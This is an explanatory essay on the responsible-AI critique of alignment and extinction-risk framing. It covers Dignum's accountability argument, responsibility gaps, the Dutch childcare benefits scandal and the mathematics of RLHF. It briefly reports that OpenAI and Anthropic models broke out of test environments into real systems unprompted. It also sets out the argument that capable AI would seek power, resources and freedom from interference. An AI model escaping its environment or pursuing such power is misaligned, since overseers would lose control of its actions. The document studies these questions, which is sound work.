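# The responsible-AI critique of AI alignment and existential risk

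## The two ways of framing AI risk, and who holds them

The responsible-AI critique is a group of objections to the way many AI researchers and companies describe the dangers of AI. The critics, most of them academics in Europe, hold that AI is a product, and that the people who design, sell and use it, and their institutions, must answer for what it does. They are skeptical that the central problem of AI safety is giving machines the right goals, and even more skeptical that AI might wipe out humanity. The best-known critic is Virginia Dignum, Professor of Responsible Artificial Intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden.

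Both views reached a wide public in one week of September 2026. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years doing research there and at its rival OpenAI, and he wrote that the two "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task.) *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans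 within the next decade.

Journalists from at least five countries asked Dignum about machines "taking control" and the odds of an AI armageddon. She published her answers on her blog on 12 September in *No, AI will not kill us all* (2026), whose headline continues, "But handing companies control without accountability might."

Coxon and Dignum agree on more than their headlines suggest. Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," and Dignum would agree. But Coxon fears a machine that its makers can't stop, while Dignum thinks a machine does only what people have given it the means to do, so she fears a company that nobody holds to account.

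### The case for worrying about alignment

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals, or respect the values, that people intend. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something else. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces this worry back to before the term existed, citing Alan Turing in 1951 and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 doubted that people could be sure of "the purpose put into the machine". In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good added that a machine able to improve itself might do so quickly and repeatedly, until people lost control of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its modern form in books published in 2014 and 2019 respectively.

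The argument for existential risk starts with how modern AI systems are built. Engineers train a system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure of what they want. That measure is never quite the thing they want, so a system can score well while learning a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. Someone notices and corrects this fault in a weak system, but correction may fail in a very capable one. A system that plans well will tend to seek money, computing power and freedom from interference, because these are useful for almost any goal, including the wrong ones. This could happen even if the system weren't conscious and didn't hate anybody.

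The worry is most serious for agents, which are software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as booking a journey or breaking into a computer network. A basic chatbot, by contrast, only returns text. At its most extreme, the argument concerns existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The argument shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Its defenders give two reasons to treat it as more than a theoretical concern. The first is that researchers have limited means of correcting AI systems. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and Hubinger conceded that his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.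 The second is that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models had broken out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Nolan reports that Marks stressed that no one had asked the models to do so.

### The case for looking at people and institutions

Dignum's side starts instead from the sociotechnical system, which is the software together with the people, organisations and rules that determine what it does in practice. Two offices might use the same program to flag benefit claims as possible fraud. In one, a caseworker checks each flag, the claimant sees the reasons and a tribunal hears appeals. In the other, a flag stops the payment and a debt notice goes out the same night. Someone who examined only the code and asked only whether it had the right goal would miss what made the second office dangerous.

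The critics call harms like these present harms, meaning damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful fraud accusations, discrimination or the displacement of workers. They think this damage results from choices. "AI is not weather," Dignum told the Carnegie Council podcast in July 2026. People build it, and they can build it differently or decline to build it. She thinks politicians have come to treat AI like the weather, as something that arrives from nowhere and that they can't change, so they can only deal with the consequences.

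This position is strong for systems like the fraud program, where the damage follows from decisions that an inquiry can reconstruct. It is less clear whether the position applies to an agent that does something none of its makers decided on, and most of the dispute with alignment researchers depends on that question.

### Virginia Dignum

Dignum's background explains a good deal about the critique. She grew up in Portugal, studied applied mathematics in Lisbon and moved in 1987 to the Netherlands, where she took a second master's degree, in AI. She then taught and developed software in Swaziland, and came to academic research late. Her 2004 doctorate from Utrecht University modelled organisations of software agents, specifying roles and rules that should hold regardless of how each agent works internally. At Delft University of Technology she continued to work on multi-agent systems, the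 study of how many agents can work together under common rules. Loughborough University's *Professor Virginia Dignum* describes her research as the specification, verification and monitoring of ethical and societal principles for autonomous systems. She is therefore a technical researcher with a technical alternative to offer, unlike critics who come to AI from law or philosophy.

Dignum's textbook *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) demands accountability, responsibility and transparency of AI. A shorter paper with the same main title, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), cites the work of her Delft colleague Jeroen van den Hoven on "design for values", a method in which engineers settle what values a product has to serve before they build it. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) argues that responsible development has to begin with the story people tell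 about AI, which should demystify what the systems can do and neither oversell nor undersell them. Her later complaints about extinction headlines grow out of this argument, which she was making before ChatGPT existed.

By then she was also advising governments. She sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. In October 2023, Umeå University announced that the United Nations had named her one of 38 experts on its AI advisory body. ELLIIT, a Swedish research network, also lists work for the OECD, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum. She leads the AI Policy Lab at Umeå.

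Her book for general readers, *The AI Paradox*, appeared in February 2026. Each chapter takes up one paradox, and the first is that the more AI can do, the more it highlights what only people can do. In her summary of the book, she writes that she is sceptical that superintelligent machines are "the most urgent threat we face". She sees the real risk as people abdicating responsibility by treating AI as if it made decisions by itself.

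### Allies, and what they disagree about

The responsible-AI school has no manifesto and no organisation that speaks for it, but its members know each other. Dignum, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mark Coeckelbergh and the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe all served on the Commission's expert group, and Dignum and van Wynsberghe helped found ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI. However, each of Dignum's allies agrees with her only on particular points.

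Her closest ally on responsibility is Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, who has argued since 2010 that robots are property and that their owners and makers must answer for them. Coeckelbergh, at the University of Vienna, adds that responsibility is always owed to somebody, so people affected by a decision have a claim to an explanation. Roel Dobbe, at Delft, draws on safety engineering. Engineers in aviation and the chemical industry learned to look for the causes of accidents in the whole system of machines, staff, procedures and management, and he wants the same done for AI.

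Other allies care more about what the extinction debate leaves out. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, has spent years documenting automated decision-making by European authorities and companies. Van Wynsberghe, now at the University of Bonn, works on the environmental costs of AI. Floridi, in a 2016 essay, called superintelligence logically possible and utterly implausible. *AGI Alarmism*, a seminar abstract by philosophers at Umeå, lists him and Dignum as opponents of the view that AI may soon match human intelligence across the board and that people should consider preparing for it now.

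Some critics also question the companies' motives. In May 2023 Bryson accused OpenAI of "regulatory disinformation" in the title of a blog post. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), of the University of Oxford, make a related argument in *Expert Comment*. They argue that the public funds and fuels this technology, and that if its makers now warn it could end humanity, the public should demand more from them than promises of economic growth.

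The school has no common answer to the question of whether machines can act in a morally significant sense, even though a good part of Dignum's case rests on one. In 2004 Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that software can count as a moral agent, accountable for what it does though not responsible for it. Van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins found no good reason, in a 2019 paper, to build machines as moral agents. Coeckelbergh has suggested that a robot's moral standing may depend on how people relate to it, which Bryson regards as the mistake to avoid.

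### How the quarrel became public

The two sides mostly ignored each other until 2023. That March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, a one-sentence statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

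Critics answered that the letters overlooked harms AI was already causing. The linguist Emily Bender was among the first, and she had an unusual reason to object, because the pause letter's first footnote cites a paper of hers in support. Bender works in the United States and belongs more to a related tradition of criticism there than to Dignum's circle. But the pause letter also called for new regulators, outside audits and liability for harm that AI causes, all of which would fit in a responsible-AI programme.

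Commentators soon divided people into two camps, "ethics" and "safety". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) argues against this division. Opinions on how capable AI is, whether it could escape control and whether companies profit from such claims tend to go together, but many people hold combinations that fit neither camp.

### Six claims that come apart

The critique combines at least six claims that are easy to conflate. Dignum's September 2026 essay moves between most of them within a few pages.

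| Question | The critics' claim | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | The people and organisations that build and deploy a system answer for what it does. | Harms for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility |
| What can alignment do? | Training a machine on human preferences can't settle whose values count, and can't replace explicit rules. | Trained systems that reliably behave well where no one could have written the rule |
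| Do machines act for themselves? | Systems have no will of their own and do only what people have made possible. | Systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, against the efforts of the people running them |
| Can anyone assess the risk? | Published odds of extinction are personal opinions with no model or data behind them. | Forecasting methods that have proved accurate on comparable questions |
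| What does the talk displace? | Attention to extinction reduces attention to, or action on, present harms (the distraction argument). | Signs that concern for both rises together |
| Whom does the talk serve? | Warnings of extinction bring AI companies prestige, investment and friendlier regulation. | Warnings that cost the companies money or freedom |

The first claim is moral and legal, the third is partly a factual claim about machines, and the last two are claims about politics and the press that a social scientist could test. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also treats the distraction argument separately from other objections.

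A company can be fully responsible for an AI system that it can't control, just as the owner of a private zoo is responsible for what an escaped tiger does, even though the owner didn't choose the attack and couldn't have stopped it. A reader can therefore fully accept Dignum's first claim, about responsibility, and still share Coxon's fear. Coxon roughly does this himself, since he blames the companies and also expects systems that can "acquire real power and resources". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work inside the companies is too weak to withstand the pressure around it, but he did not dismiss it as a sham.

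The writer Ben Tarnoff combines the claims in the opposite way. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?*, a mostly friendly review of Dignum's book, Tarnoff (2026) says that he doesn't personally worry about AI killing everyone, but he rejects her view of AI as a tool like a car. He argues that engineers can open up a car and see how it works, whereas the makers of a large language model can't say precisely why it gives a particular answer, and that people don't necessarily understand or control what they make. He would confine such systems to certain uses, while Dignum would regulate them so that they can spread safely.

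Some of the claims still depend on each other. Being unable to put a probability on extinction does not by itself justify a promise that AI will not kill us all. Dignum's headline also needs the third claim, that machines have no goals of their own to act on. *Views on AI aren't binary* also locates the main real difference between the two camps here, in how likely each thinks AI is to get out of control. The distraction argument depends on that likelihood too. News of extinction risk can crowd out news of wrongful debt notices whether or not the risk is real, but calling the risk a distraction assumes that it matters less.

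## Why responsibility is said to rest with people and institutions

The claim about responsibility has the most evidence of any the critics make. Dignum's writing from 2022 to 2026 contains all four steps of the argument for it, though she has not laid them out as a formal proof.

1. To be responsible for an outcome, one has to understand what may follow from an action and be able to answer for it afterwards. Dignum mostly takes this for granted. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) summarises her principle of accountability as a need to explain and justify decisions to users and others who deal with the system.
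2. AI systems can't do either. In her summary of *The AI Paradox*, Dignum writes that they recognise patterns and simulate human expression, but don't understand meaning and can't be responsible for consequences. *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* (Dignum, 2026) adds that they can't grasp what their outputs do to people.
3. People and organisations choose a system's goals, data, permissions and uses. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie, since the result depends just as much on the cook and the ingredients. In September 2026 Dignum wrote on her blog, Thinking in Public, that an agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, and that people grant all of them.
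4. So responsibility stays with those people and organisations, both for what the system does and for the decision to use it at all.

The argument rests almost entirely on the claim that people who deploy an AI system would remain responsible for what it does even if the system could share the blame. A hospital similarly answers for its surgeons, although surgeons are moral agents themselves. The argument hardly needs the claim that AI systems understand nothing, which is easy to dispute. Even a system that grasped the consequences of its outputs would have no money to compensate a victim and nothing to lose from a prison sentence.

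In one sentence of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum goes further than the four steps allow, writing that AI systems are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users". She then grants that systems may be autonomous and able to learn, and asks designers to plan for that. But whether an owner controls a system is a question of fact, which an argument about who should answer for the system can't settle.

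### Machines as legal persons and moral agents

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) name Joanna Bryson among those who examined the idea critically.

A legal person is anything to which the law gives rights and duties. New Zealand has given a river this status, so a parliament could do the same for a robot. Critics object that a company could then hand its riskiest work to a robot that owns nothing, and victims would have to sue the robot. Creditors of the International Tin Council faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A group of governments had set up the Council, and when it ran out of money, the British courts held that the creditors had no claim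 on the governments because their contracts were with the Council. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

Some engineers want to go beyond legal status and give machines moral reasoning. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that a machine can be in a morally serious situation without having a moral role in it. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's speech and breathing. Lives may depend on the estimate, but the operator makes the decision. They also argue that machines don't need moral reasoning to prevent harm, since manufacturers make lawnmowers safer by adding guards. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call a well-behaved robot safe rather than moral, and they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason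 about right and wrong.

One of the engineers' reasons bears directly on the dispute with alignment researchers. Complex robots will do things nobody foresaw, so a designer can't write down the right response in advance. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where such a machine operates. The makers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may have no idea which move it will make next, but this harms nobody because it can only place a stone. Their answer works as long as the restriction holds. An agent that can send email, run code and spend money is useful because it isn't restricted in this way, and each new permission removes some of the protection.

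### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dignum's list of real harms from automated decisions begins with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs the scandal from a parliamentary inquiry, an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority and correspondence with the government. The details matter because the argument depends on who decided what.

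Lawmakers made the first choices. Since 2005 the Dutch state has refunded part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96 percent for low-income households. It pays in advance and calculates the entitlement later, so parents can easily end up owing money. From 2011 the government, afraid that people were abusing the scheme, made enforcement harsher and automated much of it. The tax authorities, who ran the scheme, had to show that the money they seized covered the cost of their new fraud detection. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive, since money seized wrongly counted as much as money seized correctly.

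In 2013 the tax authorities adopted a "risk classification model", which scored applications and renewals by how likely they were to contain errors. One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. Amnesty International traces this choice to assumptions held by the system's "designer, developer and/or user", without settling which of them. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which catalogues public disputes over AI systems, gives the risk factor as dual nationality. That would be a different rule, because a parent with a Dutch and a Moroccan passport has Dutch citizenship. The model also had a self-learning part, which changed how it worked without anyone programming the changes. The tax authorities still decided to use it, without first assessing how it might affect people's rights.

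A high score stopped a family's payments at once and sent the file to an official, who saw the score but not the reasons for it. People made the decisions from there. The official could label the parent a fraudster for even a small mistake. A missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim all the benefits they had paid and cut off future ones. If a parent with the fraud label had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax authorities added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking anything. Parents with that label could no longer repay in instalments. The tax authorities used the €3,000 threshold simply to get through thousands of requests faster, and a clerk could have applied it without a computer.

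Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The courts were little help, because until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the reading of the law under which a family could lose the whole benefit over a small shortfall. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, and in August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the authorities had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. The scandal became public in 2018. Parliament appointed its inquiry committee in July 2020, the committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the cabinet fell in January 2021.

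Nobody knows exactly how many families the tax authorities harmed. Amnesty International reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021, of whom 19,000 had received €30,000 or more, and that the government had also compensated about 70,000 children. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

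In her September essay on Thinking in Public, Dignum says the families were "wrongly accused of fraud by an automated risk system". That wording is weaker than her own argument, because the system picked out files and triggered the suspension of payments, but people made the accusations. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. A fairer or more accurate model would not have changed the €3,000 threshold, the silence or the all-or-nothing reclaims.

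A system can discriminate without a learning algorithm. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how the Dutch student finance agency used simple, fixed rules from 2012 to 2023 to choose which students to check for undue grants. The rules indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

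Dignum's other two examples are similar. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government spread people's yearly income evenly over the year and compared the result with the benefits they had claimed, so someone who had worked for six months and been unemployed for six appeared to have cheated. The government sent hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices, and a Royal Commission linked the scheme to deaths. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran its local branches, because faulty accounting software showed money missing from their tills. Neither case involved machine learning. In both, officials and managers continued to trust the figures after the people accused told them the figures were wrong.

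### Many hands

People made the decisions, but that doesn't mean anyone in particular will answer for them. The title of the journalist Jesse Frederik's history of the childcare scandal translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators". Lawmakers wrote a harsh law, managers set targets, developers built a model, officials applied labels and judges deferred to them, and each could blame somebody else. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it is much older than AI.

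Dignum's remedy, as reported in *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), is to define responsibility as a chain linking a system's actions to all the decisions that its stakeholders made. This is useful guidance for an investigator, but a chain of forty people can leave each of them with very little blame. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), which compares 16 sets of ethical guidelines, separates two tasks that the word "responsibility" covers: making clear beforehand who is in charge, and finding and sanctioning wrongdoers afterwards. The Dutch authorities did badly at both, and neglecting the first makes the second much harder.

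Institutions also resist complaints. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* lists their usual responses, which include denying responsibility, playing down the harm, defending the algorithm, and conceding something small to gain time. This resistance sometimes fails, as it did in Arkansas. The state used a scoring tool that sharply cut the hours of home care people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, and legal aid groups sued. The plaintiffs relied on the court process to force the state to disclose how the tool worked, which showed that it ignored certain medical conditions. Without requiring them to prove anything about the nature of machines, a federal court ruled that the state had violated due process, and Arkansas replaced the tool in 2019.

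All of these cases support Dignum's argument, but they are easy cases for it. The Dutch tax authorities could have switched off the risk model at any time without the software getting in the way, but they did not want to. The cases therefore can't show what happens to responsibility when the people in charge want to stop a harm but don't know how, or when they didn't foresee it.

### The responsibility gap

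Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre, took up that problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from a condition most people accept, that a person is responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary machines, this gives clear results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is at fault, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. Occasionally nobody is at fault. A technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, has done nothing wrong, and society bears the loss.

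Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that learns from experience. It stores a picture of each stretch of ground it crosses, with a note of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its own route. If it falls into a hole, the operator did not command the move, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and correctly written and that the rover acquired the experience behind the fatal choice only on Mars. Matthias makes the same point with a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and with a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

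Matthias argues that engineers can't remove such errors by working more carefully, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. They also can't read what a neural network has stored; they can only test it and watch what it does. As programmers move from writing instructions to training networks, they hand control to the machine and its surroundings, and Matthias thinks it unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control. Society can either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face what he named the responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

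If he is right, the fourth step of Dignum's argument fails. Machines can't be responsible, but it wouldn't follow that people are, because it could be that nobody is.

The Dutch model had the features that worried Matthias, since it changed itself and officials couldn't see how it worked. But it left only a small gap in responsibility. Somebody could certainly be blamed for including nationality among its inputs, and for stopping a family's income because of a score no official could explain, even if perhaps nobody could be blamed for a particular weight the model had learned.

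### Blame for deploying an unpredictable system

That suggests a general reply, which is to look at the earlier decision to sell or deploy the machine. Somebody decided to sell families with small children a robot dog that changes its own gait, even if nobody decided that it should gallop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this to a military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it kills civilians, and to a car company manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that its engineers can't predict its behaviour well enough. Both could and should have known better. Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, allowing that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts if it didn't properly advertise their dangers.

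The reply applies to most of what AI companies do today, because they publish documents describing how their models misbehave, and a company that has described a fault can hardly claim it didn't know. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci admit that the reasoning is more controversial for the engineers who develop a technology, since they have less say over its release.

There is also a limit to how much people can be blamed for the earlier decision. Suppose a company tested its product thoroughly, warned its customers, and released it because it would probably save lives, but the product then caused harm that no test had suggested. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller say that nobody is to blame in such a case and that this is acceptable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and people still build them. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*,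 a handbook chapter written in reply to Matthias, likewise argues that AI need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are harmless. But they point out that engineers have an established standard of reasonable care for bridges and nobody has one yet for AI, so people can dispute whether a company took every reasonable precaution. If the experts who build the systems also set the standard, they will tend to find that they met it.

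Their larger contribution is to divide the problem into four gaps, only one of which Matthias wrote about. The Dutch scandal illustrates all four.

| Gap | What is missing | Illustration from the Dutch case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who intended, foresaw or controlled the wrong | Changes that the model made to its own scoring |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to one another | Officials who acted on a score without seeing its basis |
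| Public accountability | Public bodies that explain their decisions to citizens | Parents who asked what was wrong and got silence |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Managers who introduced the model without assessing its effect on people's rights |

A learning machine can widen all four gaps, but a large bureaucracy can produce them without AI. On this view, Matthias's gap is a real but fairly narrow problem, and Dignum's school is better equipped to close the other three.

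Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to close responsibility gaps through meaningful human control, an idea from the debate on autonomous weapons. They adopt a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the whole sociotechnical system to respond to the reasons of the people who ought to count and to the relevant facts about its environment. The second, tracing, requires that for each relevant action, at least one person in the chain from design to use understands what the system can and can't do and knows that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does.

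They test the idea on the death of a pedestrian in Arizona, whom an Uber test car hit while driving itself with a human operator on board. Legal responsibility fell on the operator, who could have braked. Tracking also implicates Uber, which wanted to try out features on public roads before they were safe, and Arizona's authorities, who had allowed such tests to attract technology companies. The car's behaviour reflected their plans at least as much as it reflected the operator's actions. Under tracing, the operator's responsibility depends on whether she had received the training and support needed to stay alert in a car that usually drives itself. If she hadn't, she is partly a scapegoat.

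Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe both conditions as forms of alignment, one between the system and people's reasons and the other between the system and people's capacities. They apply the word to the whole arrangement of machines and staff, while most alignment researchers apply it to the machine. In a footnote, they admit that some systems may be incompatible with meaningful human control. Their examples include systems that reprogram themselves in ways that no longer demonstrably follow the reasons of designers, regulators and users, and artificial general intelligence, which they called science-fictional in 2021. The theory therefore gives a reason not to release such systems rather than a guarantee that people can control them.

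### Cause, blame and liability

Critics of the whole debate have suggested that the concept of "responsibility" is poorly suited to it. *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) argues that the word hides how complicated moral situations are, and recommends a more varied vocabulary. At a minimum, three meanings of the word need to be distinguished, because Dignum's argument is stronger for some than for others.

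Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it contributed to it, so a machine can be causally responsible in the same way as a worn tyre. *Responsibility of AI Systems* describes how investigators trace a specific event back to who or what brought it about. Dignum writes on Thinking in Public that an agent does nothing that people haven't first made possible. This causal claim is true but weak. An airport makes possible everything a smuggler does there, but we learn little from that about what the airport's managers chose or could have stopped. The fact that someone enabled an act is a reason to examine their conduct, but it doesn't settle what the examination will find.

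Moral responsibility also requires knowledge and some control at the time of the decision. Most of the Dutch decisions easily meet that standard. When an agent is unpredictable, blame attaches to the decision to build or release it, and the degree of blame depends on what the company knew and how carefully it acted. Dignum can accept that result, but it means she can't infer how guilty a company is from the damage its agent did, and in some cases there may be no guilty party.

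Matthias treats legal and moral responsibility together, which makes his gap look wider than it is, because many legal systems already make manufacturers pay for defective products whether or not anyone was at fault. A parliament can close a gap in liability by passing a statute, and European law has gone some way towards this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability alone. A rich company may simply pay, and victims don't learn from compensation why the harm happened or whether it will happen again.

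The strongest part of the argument is that whoever builds or deploys a system has a duty to find out what it may do, explain it to the people it affects, and remedy any harm it causes. These duties apply even if the system is intelligent and its owner could not have predicted everything it did.

### Answering for a system and being able to steer it

Alignment researchers can accept nearly all of this. Their work can make a system safer without relieving people of responsibility for it, just as better brakes don't relieve a driver of responsibility for the car. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of creating robots that are moral agents in their own right, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins did, because making a moral agent may require something like consciousness, and an agent that really chose its own values might choose the wrong ones. They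 note that many researchers have instead tried to teach human values to systems that remain tools, or to build those values in. Even Dignum, in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, wants technical and legal work to ensure that people "align an intelligent system's goals with human values".

However, the critics are right to watch for misuse of the vocabulary. An institution could use "the model was misaligned" as an excuse, as the Dutch tax office used "the computer flagged it", and it would be a bad excuse for the same reason. But the phrase may still accurately describe what went wrong, and engineers need that description to fix the fault.

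Establishing who is responsible doesn't fix the problem. The zoo owner is responsible for the escaped tiger, but the tiger is still loose. OpenAI was responsible for its agents in July 2026, but that did not help it foresee their break-in. Van Lier and colleagues describe the difficulty as a trade-off. To get robots that can handle tasks and places their designers never imagined, people have to give up control over what the robots learn and how they carry out their tasks. Permissions limit what such a machine can do, but they don't determine what it does within those limits.

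Dignum could fairly answer that accountability produces control in the long run. Companies that expect to pay for harm will test more, release less and hire more safety engineers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise warn that people who can escape blame have less reason to prevent harm. Accountability is probably how flying became safe, but it depended on two conditions. Engineers had to be able to find the fault once they had a reason to look, and enough people had to be left after each accident to investigate it and change the rules. Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which puts the first condition in doubt for the most capable systems. The second fails by definition in a catastrophe on the scale that Coxon fears. No tribunal would remain and there would be nobody to compensate, so only duties that apply before the harm are useful against that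 kind of risk.

Those duties may be stricter than either side usually says. Matthias thought the gap unavoidable because he assumed that society couldn't do without learning machines. *Fear, Futures, Responsibility* rejects that assumption, since for Dignum no technology is inevitable and people can always decide otherwise. If so, a company that can neither predict what its agent will do nor limit the damage has no excuse for deploying it. Van Lier and colleagues take a similar position from the alignment side. They hold that full alignment is impossible, so developers should treat a robot like a playground, where some child will eventually fall and the builder's job is to keep the fall short and the ground soft. The remaining risk has to be limited, justified and open to reassessment. If a developer can't reduce it enough, closer alignment alone doesn't make the robot acceptable.

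## The case against aligning AI by learned human preferences

A developer who accepts all of these duties still has to get the system to behave well. Chatbot makers have mostly relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. The responsible-AI school's most detailed attack on alignment targets this technique. Part of it concerns the instructions that companies give their raters, and another part, which requires a little mathematics, concerns what happens when raters disagree.

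### From ratings to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text from the internet, but a likely continuation isn't always a helpful or safe answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem in its model GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors and used a three-step process.

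1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number, with higher numbers for answers that raters would prefer.
3. The language model answered thousands more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the researchers adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

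By the contractors' standards, the training worked well. They preferred the answers of a small version of the new model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In tasks that supplied all the relevant facts, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3's.

The second step assumes a formula for how raters choose. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out along with the rest of the mathematics:

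P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two answers to the same prompt, P is the probability that a rater picks a, and r(a) and r(b) are the rewards, or scores, that the reward model gives the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, a rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If r(a) is higher than r(b) by 1, P is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, P is 95 percent. Engineers look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

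In the third step, they adjust the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. The model in training is π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it answers x with y. π_ref is the model before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from the old one. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's answers, and it equals zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Engineers include this penalty because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from. Without the penalty, training can push the language model towards odd answers that happen to score well, or towards repeating one high-scoring answer.

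### Sixty raters against forty

If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer a and the other 40 prefer answer b, the reward model fits their votes best when σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.6, which means r(a) − r(b) = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Rafailov and colleagues also give the exact solution to the training problem, which is a model whose probability of giving each answer is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). If the original model was equally likely to give a or b, this model's odds of giving a rather than b are therefore 1.5^(1/β).

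| Penalty β | Odds of a over b | How often the model gives b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40 times in 100 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 17 times in 1,000 |
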